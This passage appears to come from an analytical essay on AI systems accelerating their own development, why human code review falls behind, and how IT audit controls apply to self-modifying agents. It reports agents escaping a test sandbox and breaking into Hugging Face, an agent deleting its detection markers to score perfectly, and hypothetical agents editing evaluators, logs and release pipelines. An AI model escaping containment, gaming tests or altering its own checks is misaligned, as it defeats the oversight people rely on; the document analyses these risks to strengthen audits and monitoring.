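Acceleration might also be limited to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than in the messier work that makes up most of the economy. The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms. A system's general usefulness could therefore rise slowly while its ability to modify AI systems rose fast, and a risk model based on its performance in ordinary business tasks would not detect the faster rise.

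### Amdahl's law

The parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose that building a model takes 100 days, and that AI speeds up 80 days of that work tenfold. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the whole job takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 5 times. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic cites to explain why human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

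According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce found that AI agents at the company spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person's instruction, decision or approval. If so, a model that worked ten times as fast would shorten the average session by only 18%.

But the part that AI can't speed up can shrink. If AI took over half of the remaining 20 days' work at the same tenfold speed, the job would take 19 days, and the ceiling would rise from 5 to 10. A runaway depends on whether some part of AI research will stay out of AI's reach. The main candidates are computing power, the time that experiments take, and research judgement.

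### Computing power and experiment time

Most ideas for improving AI need testing, and tests use scarce chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. If extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments, a laboratory that adds a million AI researchers but no more chips gains very little. One attempt to measure how far researchers and experiments can substitute for each other was inconclusive.

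Also, some algorithms are useful only in large training runs. In that case AI might keep finding better algorithms, but models would stop improving once the supply of chips stopped growing.

The first of two replies to this argument is that better algorithms let a company do more with the chips it already has. In a November 2026 video for prospective investors, which Willison transcribed, Anthropic gave the example of a fourfold "compute multiplier", which would let it train the same model with 25 units of computing power instead of 100. It also said that Claude had got itself running on a new make of chip in three days, a job that used to take dozens of engineers months. A company selling shares has an incentive to choose its best examples, but savings of this kind do free computing power for experiments.

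Better models also bring in more revenue, which AI companies can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this second feedback loop is clearly already operating inside those companies. It is slower because data centres need land, electricity and permission. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

More chips let a laboratory run a hundred experiments side by side, but an experiment that depends on their results still has to wait. AI therefore helps most where checking is quick, and those gains can run out. For example, if a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly exhausts one kind of improvement and progress then slows until AI learns to help with another.

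### Research judgement

Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running. Anthropic tested this skill using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the proposal with what the researcher did. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

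Those moments were chosen because the researcher had done badly, so the result shows that the models could often improve on a mistake. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

Claude has done better when people supplied the goal. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Cunningham and colleagues review other published work in which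 AI systems that attempted research alone showed weaknesses in carrying out experiments as well as in taste.

Anthropic replies that the missing judgement may matter less than it seems. Ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never acquires good judgement, each researcher can direct much more work than before. This is a good argument that research will go faster, but a weaker one for self-sustaining acceleration, because people's attention remains the fixed 20% that limits the total speedup under Amdahl's law.

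Sceptics think that several such brakes will act together. *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models will become central to AI development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power also adds loss and repetition. In the growth model, this claim means that λ is small. If every extra agent mostly repeats the others' work, the loop is unlikely to pass the threshold. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the bottlenecks are structural, and that people overstate how far laboratories could get round them by using new models internally before releasing them.

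There are strong arguments that limits on the loop will keep it from accelerating forever, but they are less convincing against a burst of a year or two. Such a burst could happen before the limits took effect, and it would be long enough to disrupt an annual audit.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does.

| Company | Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
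|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of production code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | Level in 2024 | 8 times that level, second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude's speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI R&D that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
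| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily spending on AI | Near $0, February 2026 | About $600, late August 2026 |

Anthropic's 80% figure is Claude's share of the lines merged into production code, meaning lines accepted into the software the company runs. Its leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code. Both figures count every line equally, though a single line in a training program can matter more than a thousand in a settings page. A person may also have made every important decision about a program that Claude wrote.

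The eightfold rise in code per engineer has a similar problem, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but they may have done little to produce a better model.

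The training-code test is better controlled because Anthropic sets every new model the same task, which makes comparisons between models informative. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude's 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original program left, and production code leaves much less, so the figure doesn't show how much faster real training would be. When AlphaEvolve made one of Google's routines 23% faster, Gemini's training time fell by only 1%.

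Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closest to measuring how far the loop has closed. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August 2026, AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of the measured work, and none of the work was at AL5.

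Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The company admits that laboratories have no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&amp;D work*. A model that overrates its own contributions would inflate the index, and readers outside the company couldn't tell.

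The index also measures a share of work, not a share of progress. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% went no faster, research overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the work that people and Claude share.

Willison describes a chart in *Research acceleration* that shows OpenAI's daily spending on agents rising from about $150 per researcher in June and July to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running coding agents internally grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. Both figures measure resources used, so they suggest that OpenAI's managers find the agents worth paying for but don't measure how much research resulted.

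### How much faster the research goes

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. Their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was lower. People are poor judges of this, and Todd points to a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

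Making researchers more productive also speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because research needs chips as well as people. Todd estimates that researchers who are 1.6 times as productive would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that even the fourfold productivity gain would less than double the pace of progress. The company wrote in an August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR later put the speed-up at about 1.9 times.

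Progress is faster by all of these estimates, but something other than a closing loop could be the cause. Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index. Todd considers whether this was the start of an acceleration, but thinks it was more likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating.

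To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know whether each gain in capability adds more to research than the last one did. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could publish, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produced. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, find that no laboratory reports such things systematically. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

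## Why human review falls behind

How fast people can repair flaws in a self-improving system depends on how many changes they can review, how quickly they notice faults, and whether they understand what they are reviewing. Any one of these can fail even when the others don't. A team might review every change without understanding it, or be able to understand a fault but notice it only a month after it has spread.

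### How many changes people can review

Suppose a laboratory's reviewers can check 200 changes a day, and 160 arrive each day at first. If arrivals double every four months and review capacity stays the same, the reviewers will fall behind within six weeks.

| Month | Changes arriving per day | Share that reviewers can fully check | Minutes per change if they look at everything |
|---|---|---|---|
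| 0 | 160 | 100% | 30 |
| 4 | 320 | 63% | 19 |
| 8 | 640 | 31% | 9 |
| 12 | 1,280 | 16% | 5 |

Doubling the number of reviewers would give the laboratory four more months. The reviewers could also concentrate on the riskiest changes, but they would have to identify those changes before reading them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a one-line edit that looked routine but would have broken a live service's authentication, the part that checks who is logging in. An automated reviewer caught it, and the engineer later said they would have missed it.

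The closest real measurement comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at an ordinary software company. In June 2025, their chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (bundles of code changes that a developer submits for approval). By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Output had doubled about every eight months, half the pace in the example, and the load on each reviewer had still doubled.

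Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Volume also tripled, so the number of unreviewed pull requests rose more than these percentages suggest. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human reviewer. By April 2026, that 100 had grown to 310, of which about 99 had no human reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

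In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that human comments did not keep pace with code output in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate where the researchers could detect AI use, and to 46% elsewhere. People were therefore writing roughly as many comments as before, but on nearly three times as much code. Comments are only a rough proxy for attention, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to say.

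Quality did not visibly decline at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the lost review had added little. He and colleagues read the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that neither measure captures incidents, undiscovered defects or code that is hard to maintain. Developers reverse changes that break something, but an edit that disables a safety check may break nothing that anyone notices, and the agent that deleted its own detection markers got a perfect score.

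### How long a fault goes unnoticed

A fault stays out of the next version only if someone notices and removes it before the developers build that version. Suppose this takes reviewers 12 days, however often new versions appear. If a new version appears every 90 days, a fault that arises at a random moment has about a 13% chance of being inherited. With a 24-day cycle, the chance is 50%. With a cycle of 12 days or less, the next version always inherits the fault, and later ones may too.

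A twelve-day delay between an AI system's escape and the start of containment is realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal security test got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped to the internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. On 20 July, it connected the two and began containment.

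A 12-day delay fits within one cycle at a company that trains a new model every few months, but it can span many cycles of a faster loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds in about two weeks, so nearly 70 rounds would have passed during a 12-day delay.

The delay looks longer when measured from the first warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, 23 days before containment. Staff traced the activity to the agents but let the test continue. A month before the alert, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. A faster alarm would not have helped much unless somebody had understood what it meant. Axios also reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their restrictions. Such rewards can reinforce the behaviour, so a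 company that is slow to act on a warning may be training its agents to repeat it.

Ordinary bugs can also take weeks to fix. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to its coding tool that was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to an idle session. A bug made the tool delete it on every later turn as well, so Claude seemed forgetful. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic shipped the change on 26 March 2026 and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days later.

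Two other changes also made the tool worse that spring, affecting different users at different times. Together they looked like a general decline, and Anthropic at first found reports of it hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. This suggests that people take longer to notice a fault and trace its cause when more changes overlap, so detection may slow down just as the cycle speeds up.

A fault in the training process can affect several models before anyone notices it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed about 8% of a model's written reasoning to the reward function, which scores behaviour during training. Developers try to keep that reasoning unscored, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out the parts that would alert a monitor. The error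 went unnoticed long enough to affect Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos. Correcting the code protects future models but doesn't repair those three. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, removing a flaw from a trained model means retraining it, and the developer may not be able to detect the flaw.

### Whether reviewers understand what they approve

Reviewers who rely on AI may also get worse at reviewing. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI did worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they saved no significant time. The result may not hold for experts working on code they know, but when AI writes most of the code, much of it is new to experts too.

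The evidence from inside the laboratories is anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic quotes an employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Neither company publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what the AI produces. Both report how often people step in to correct an agent, but this doesn't measure understanding, because a person may step in after understanding the code or simply because the output was wrong. A person still approves the work when Claude "leads", but could approve it without being able to explain it.

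An approval given without comprehension still establishes who is responsible and leaves a record to investigate, so Bodkin and colleagues go a little too far in calling it meaningless. But it isn't evidence that a second person has checked the change, which is usually why a company asks for approval.

### Reviewing goals and results instead

Managers agree with their staff on what the work should achieve and judge the results, without reading every line. People could supervise AI in the same way, and many already do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, finds that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

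This would save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose that each goal in the hypothetical laboratory covers 100 changes, and that reviewing a goal and its results takes ten times as long as reviewing one change. The reviewers would then keep up for almost 15 months instead of less than six weeks. At that pace of growth, they would still fall behind eventually, but they might use the extra time to find a better method.

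Reviewers can rely on test results only if the results reveal the faults that matter. The system must have no access to the tests, and the tests have to cover harms that the goal doesn't mention. Someone also has to check how the system reached any unusually good result. These requirements are especially hard to meet when the goal is a more capable model, because nobody has a complete test for what such a model might do.

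### AI that reviews AI

Automated review can grow with the number of changes. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and it already relies on a team of Claude agents to look for bugs in nearly every pull request, though a person still decides whether to approve. The company said in March 2026 that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Anthropic, which also sells the tool, says an average review takes around 20 minutes and costs $15–25. At $20 each, reviewing all 1,280 daily changes in month 12 of the example would cost about $25,600 a day, which a large laboratory could afford.

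But someone has to respond to the comments. If 54% of those 1,280 changes received them, about 690 a day would need a response, more than three times as many as the human reviewers can handle. The laboratory could let agents respond as well, but then people would have almost no part in the process.

How much the automated reviewer catches is uncertain. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. That is a real gain, because the company's engineers had missed these bugs. In the example, though, cutting faults by a third would offset less than two and a half months of growth, if changes kept containing faults at the same rate. Anthropic also says that its engineers had written the code in question. The test therefore shows that Claude can find people's mistakes, but it is much weaker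 evidence that Claude can find its own, since author and reviewer may then share blind spots.

Anthropic later ran its review tool on the change that had made Claude forgetful, with the surrounding code available. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, so a reviewer evidently needs both enough ability and enough context. This is weak evidence of how Opus 4.7 would do in routine review, because it is easier to find a bug in a change already known to contain one.

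AI review could replace much human reading if the reviewer's mistakes were different enough from the author's, and if people kept measuring how much it missed. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to measure this by telling an AI to sabotage research and checking whether the oversight system detects it. Bodkin and colleagues would not accept AI review as a substitute for human understanding without proof that it is adequate, and they say people must also understand the code that runs the reviewer. Proof seems too much to ask, since nobody has proved that human review is adequate either. A detection rate on planted faults would be a fairer standard for both, although it could cover only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

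### Stopping points between training runs

Large training runs still take weeks or months and use a lot of scarce computing power, so somebody has to decide to start one. Bodkin and colleagues list large-scale training among the stages that normally require a laboratory's approval, and they expect its computing needs to make secret projects difficult. Developers could stop before each run, examine the current system and refuse to continue, however fast agents write code.

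A pause gives reviewers time to run tests, but not enough time to read all the changes they haven't checked. In the last three months of the example's first year, about 90,000 changes arrive and the reviewers check 18,000. They would need almost another year to read the rest. Instead, they can use the pause to test the system as a whole and investigate whatever looks wrong.

The stopping point must also come before the change that matters. An agent that improves its own scaffold doesn't need a training run, so it can go through many versions between two approvals. A model can also do harm before release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. And if better algorithms shorten training runs, the stopping points will come closer together, leaving less time for each review.

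Finally, someone has to be willing to stop the work. OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed a release after the Hugging Face incident, which shows that a leading company can do this. But on 27 June its staff let the test continue despite an alert, even though much less was at stake in stopping.

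## What an IT audit tests, and which tests stop working

Auditors sample the changes to a system instead of reviewing every one, and they test the controls that all changes pass through. A company can therefore make thousands of changes a year and still get a clean report. When an agent modifies itself, some of these tests still work, but others can find no problems and still provide little assurance.

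Suppose the payroll company from the earlier example uses an AI agent to check overtime claims. The agent pays the claims that look right and holds the rest for a manager. It also improves itself every month. The current version writes edits to itself and tests them on a file of old claims for which the company knows the right answers. About 250 edits pass, and together they make the next version. Some change the scaffold, some retrain the weights, and some change the evaluator, which here means the file of old claims, the scoring code and the pass mark. After a year, the agent has gone through twelve new versions and about 3,000 changes.

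The agent decides what the company pays, so its mistakes end up in the accounts. At most large companies listed in the United States, auditors must test the controls behind the accounts under *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). These controls include the IT general controls over program changes, access and operations, which every application depends on. IT auditors also use two frameworks from their professional association, ISACA. COBIT describes how a company should manage its IT, and the IT Audit Framework (ITAF), which reached its fifth edition in 2026, sets out how auditors should plan, perform and report their work. ISACA requires auditors who hold its CISA certificate to follow ITAF.

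### The baseline and the list of changes

The auditor first decides what belongs to the system and records a baseline, a tested state to compare later changes with. Under COBIT, a company should define its key IT resources and track how they relate, according to the summary in The Art of Service's *COBIT 2019 BAI10*. This step assumes someone can list everything that determines how the system behaves.

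The auditor can copy the scaffold's files, but the copy has to include the agent's memory and stored skills, which the company may regard as data rather than software. The auditor can also record a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if any number in it changes. A matching fingerprint shows that the weights are the same, while a different one shows only that something changed. The evaluator is the easiest part to leave out, because test files usually count as developers' tools and aren't involved in payments. Here they belong in the audit because they determine what the next version will be like.

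If the company rents its model from an AI provider, the auditor may not have access to the weights. When a supplier's services are part of a company's information system, the PCAOB lets the company's auditor use a report from the supplier's auditor. The company's auditor must check which period the report covers and ask what has changed since. A report covering a period that ends in September is weak evidence about a model the provider introduced in October.

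Next, the auditor asks for a complete list of changes. Reading the list can't reveal what is missing from it, so a careful auditor also starts from the running system and traces each difference back to an entry. This works well for scaffold code under version control, but less well if the agent saves notes during ordinary work or builds a tool mid-task, as Live-SWE-agent does, because those changes never go through a release. A retraining run may appear as a single entry even though it changed billions of numbers. The pass mark may be stored in a settings table that nobody thinks of as part of the program.

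Auditors already know about the settings problem; the PCAOB's own example is an automated interest calculation that depends on a table of rates. They also know not to trust a list without testing the system that produced it. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis* explains that, under rules the PCAOB adopted in 2024, auditors who test controls over electronic information should include the related IT general controls where they apply. If the agent can edit the list of its own changes, those controls have failed, and the auditor has no reliable population to sample from.

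### What 25 clean changes show

Suppose the list is complete. The auditor picks 25 of the 3,000 changes at random and finds that all 25 went through the required steps. If a share p of all changes had skipped a step, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − p)^25. This chance equals 10% when p = 1 − 0.1^(1/25), or about 0.088, so the auditor can say with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below about 9%.

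To apply that figure to any particular month, the auditor has to assume that one process produced all 3,000 changes. That assumption is reasonable when the same managers follow the same rule all year, but twelve versions of the agent produced these changes, and each may have followed the rule differently. Only about two of the 25 sampled changes come from each version, and two clean changes support an upper bound of 1 − 0.1^(1/2), or about 68%. So the average for the year is probably below 9%, but the auditor can't rule out that version 12 skipped a step in two thirds of its changes. Version 12's changes also go into the version the company will use in January.

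A random sample can also miss a bad month. If one version skipped a step in half its changes and the others never did, the overall failure rate would be about 4%, and a sample of 25 would miss the problem 35% of the time. To get the 9% bound for every version, the auditor would have to test 25 changes from each, or 300 in all. If a new version appeared every day, the auditor would have to check nearly every change.

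Carmichael (2026), who led the development of the new ITAF, describes a shift from small samples to testing whole populations, and asks why auditors shouldn't test 100% of transactions. A script could compare all 3,000 changes with their approval and test records within minutes. This would remove sampling error for any step that leaves a reliable record, but it wouldn't show whether the tests were any good. Node 114, the agent that got a perfect score by removing its detection markers, would have passed such a check because the test had run and the score was on file.

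A low failure rate also doesn't mean that the failures are minor. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time, which makes sense for payroll, where one skipped approval usually means one wrong payment. But one bad edit to the procedure that writes later edits can affect every version that follows, as happened when an instruction to skip certificate checks spread to an agent's successors. The auditor should therefore test every change to the evaluator and the improvement procedure, and sample only the other changes. The auditor can identify most of the changes that must all be tested by where the edit was made.

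### Request, approval, test and release

For each change in the sample, the auditor looks for a request that explains what should change and why, an approval, a test result and a record of the release. Under COBIT, companies should manage all changes in a controlled way, including emergency ones (The Art of Service, *COBIT 2019 BAI06*), and test new solutions before formally accepting them (The Art of Service, *COBIT 2019 BAI07*). Georgia's state government has a similar rule, the Georgia Technology Authority's *Manage Changes*, which requires staff to log, assess and authorise changes before making them and to compare the results with the plan afterwards.

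These checks assume that the approver can tell what a change will do. A manager who reads a scaffold edit such as "hold any claim above 20 hours" can tell what it will do. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to perform it effectively. So if a manager approved 250 edits in one afternoon, about one a minute, an auditor could reasonably conclude that the control wasn't working, even with all 250 approvals on file.

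A request to change the weights might be "retrain on last quarter's claims". Nobody can read the new weights, so the manager has to rely on the test score. The test also has to cover more than it would for ordinary software. A programmer can often show that an edit to the overtime code has no effect on holiday pay, but retraining a model on overtime claims could change how it handles holiday pay or anything else.

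Changes to the evaluator damage the audit trail most. Suppose version 7 removes 30 old claims from the test file because it classifies them as mislabelled. That may be correct, but the new evaluator then tests all later changes, and the record still shows "pass" for each one. In December, "pass" refers to a different standard from the one the company approved in January.

The auditor can detect this by running version 12 on January's evaluator. If version 12 scores 96% on December's evaluator and 81% on January's, the company has to explain the gap. This is a form of re-performance, which means repeating the work to check the result. The PCAOB ranks re-performance as the strongest kind of test, above inspecting documents, watching people work and asking questions, and says that asking questions alone isn't enough to show that a control is effective. An agent's explanation of its own edit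 is an answer to a question, so it shouldn't count for much either, even if it's convincing.

Re-performance is possible only if the company has kept the old versions and the old evaluators. The auditor may also need to run each test several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Testing with new claims would also help, and the PCAOB already tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. With a self-improving agent, the company would also have to keep the auditor's claims out of the training data.

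### Two accounts and one model

Separation of duties usually means that the person who implements a change doesn't authorise it, and that someone independent moves it into use (Wolters Kluwer, 2024). The auditor tests this by comparing the account that wrote each change with the account that approved it. If the two always differ, the control passes.

Comparing the author's account with the approver's is useful because two accounts normally belong to two people, who notice different things and would have to conspire to get a bad change through. Now suppose one instance of the agent writes each edit and another approves it from a separate account. The auditor finds no violations in 3,000 changes, but both instances use the same weights, so they may make the same mistakes without any conspiracy. When the company retrains the model, any flaw in the new weights affects both. An approver that runs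 on a different model is better, but if the author can edit the evaluator, the approver still relies on test results that the author can influence.

A PCAOB rule covers how far auditors may rely on work by a company's own staff. Auditors have to consider both the competence and the objectivity of those staff, and they shouldn't use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. The same reasoning applies to approvals when an agent's copies act as reviewers. Making the agent more capable makes its copies more competent reviewers but no more independent.

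### Access and logs

The auditor also gets a list of everyone who can change the program, its data or its settings, and checks whether they need that access for their jobs. The auditor then reads the logs to see how people used the most powerful accounts. These tests work only if a list of permissions shows what a user can do, and users can't alter the logs.

Scaffold edits weaken the first assumption. Suppose the agent has always had permission to read personnel records and to write to a shared folder. In May it builds a tool that saves its working notes to the folder, and the notes include salaries that most employees shouldn't see. Nobody has granted a new permission, so the access list is the same as in April.

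Retraining can have the same effect without any new tool. If the new model can find a security hole that the old one couldn't, it can do more with the same permissions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working in an environment that OpenAI had built to isolate them. A list of permissions shows what the company has allowed. That was a good guide to what a payroll clerk could do, but a capable agent may be able to do more than the list shows.

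Logs are easier to protect. If the agent's scaffold writes them, an edit to the scaffold can change what they record. The company can avoid this by having a separate system record the agent's actions, using accounts the agent can't access. The auditor can then compare that record with the scaffold's logs. The evaluator's results should be protected in the same way, so that the agent can't rewrite them after a test has run.

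### A conclusion about the year

The auditor's conclusion covers either a date or a period. Under AS 2201, the opinion on a company's controls applies to a single date, usually the end of the year, but the auditor needs evidence that the controls worked for long enough before then. To rely on a control when auditing the year's accounts, the auditor needs evidence that it worked throughout the period of reliance.

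Both requirements depend on a control lasting long enough to test. If managers replace a control in August, the PCAOB lets the auditor test only the new one for the year-end opinion, provided it has been in place long enough. If the agent rewrites its checking rules every month, December's rules may be too new to test. To rely on the agent's checks for the whole year, the auditor would have to test twelve sets of rules.

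Auditors often do much of their testing in the autumn and then update it at the end of the year. The PCAOB says the amount of extra evidence they need depends partly on the length of the remaining period and whether anything significant may have changed. For stable payroll software, a few questions may be enough. But if they tested the agent at the end of September, three new versions would have appeared by year-end.

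The auditor also can't rely on the fact that the company paid everyone correctly. The PCAOB says auditors can't infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts. The agent's approval step might have done nothing all year while the agent happened to make no serious mistakes.

If the agent has overwritten its old versions or their logs, the auditor may be unable to do the necessary tests. AS 2201 already requires an auditor in that position to withdraw or to disclaim an opinion, which means formally stating that they don't have one. The auditor could separately report that version 12, with a given fingerprint, passed a given set of tests on 31 December. That report would be useful, but it would apply only until version 13 appeared.

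### Relying on last year's test

Auditors can sometimes avoid repeating a test, as with the payroll program's unchanged overtime calculation, because software isn't subject to human lapses such as fatigue or forgetfulness. The PCAOB calls this "benchmarking" and lets an auditor rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control under two conditions. First, the general controls over program changes, access and operations must be effective, and the auditor must continue to test them. Second, the auditor must verify that the automated control hasn't changed since the earlier test.

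The compilation date is one piece of evidence for the second condition, because it shows when programmers last turned the source code into a running program. Benchmarking works best for stable software, especially purchased software that the customer can't modify. Even then, the auditor has to establish a new baseline from time to time.

The overtime agent is close to the worst case because it changes every month and may be able to alter some of the general controls. The compilation date could also mislead the auditor. The program that runs the agent loads the prompts and weights as data, so changing them doesn't require recompiling the program, and it might still show a January date in December.

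The company could still use benchmarking for a part it keeps fixed. Suppose a separate program, which the agent can't edit, blocks any overtime payment above $2,000. The auditor tests the program once and checks each year that nobody has changed it.

But an unchanged control can still stop working. The PCAOB tells auditors who are deciding when to retest a control to consider whether anything else it depends on has changed. Its example is a control that relies on a file containing only positive amounts and fails when negative amounts start to appear. Similarly, the $2,000 limit works only if each claim arrives as one payment. If version 9 starts splitting large claims into several payments because this clears the queue faster, the limit no longer protects the company, even though its program is unchanged and the fingerprint still matches.

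### Testing the release pipeline instead

Auditors already have methods for auditing software that changes often. Many companies release software several times a day, and nobody expects an auditor to read each release. Carmichael writes that frequent releases quickly make point-in-time assurance outdated, and that the new ITAF encourages dashboards, automated control checks and recurring analysis. Auditors can also test the release pipeline, the automated sequence of steps every change goes through before it reaches users.

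For example, a pipeline might reject any change that lacks a second person's approval or fails its tests. The auditor tries to release an unapproved change and confirms that the pipeline rejects it. The auditor then checks who can turn the rule off and whether anyone did so during the year. The auditor may learn as much from one attempt as from a large sample, because the software applies the same rule to every change. For the same reason, AS 2201 treats automated controls as generally less risky than manual ones when the IT general controls work.

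This reply removes much of the sampling problem. If one unchanged pipeline enforced approval for all 3,000 changes, one process produced all the approvals, and the 9% bound applies to every version, even though twelve versions wrote the changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine worked roughly like this. Its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were fixed, so an auditor could have tested them once and relied on them for all 80 rounds.

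For the method to work, the agent must be unable to alter the pipeline, its tests or its logs. Changes to memory and weights must also go through the pipeline, and the tests must detect the faults that matter. These conditions also apply to human programmers. If a programmer can switch off the approval rule, an auditor will report that as a weakness whether or not the programmer has done it. An agent with no more access than an ordinary programmer doesn't seem to need a new kind of audit.

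The method starts to fail if the company lets the agent improve the pipeline. A payroll company has little reason to do this, but an AI laboratory has a strong one, because its tests, training programs and review tools are among the things most worth improving. Anthropic already uses Claude agents to review nearly every pull request. If the same agent writes the changes, the tests and the reviews, a working pipeline shows only that the agent applied its own standards.

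Suppose version 7 gains the ability to edit the pipeline halfway through the year. Around 12 of the 25 samples come from the first six versions and support a bound of about 17% for the first half. The auditor can't calculate a bound for the second half from the pipeline's records, because the agent could have changed what the pipeline recorded.

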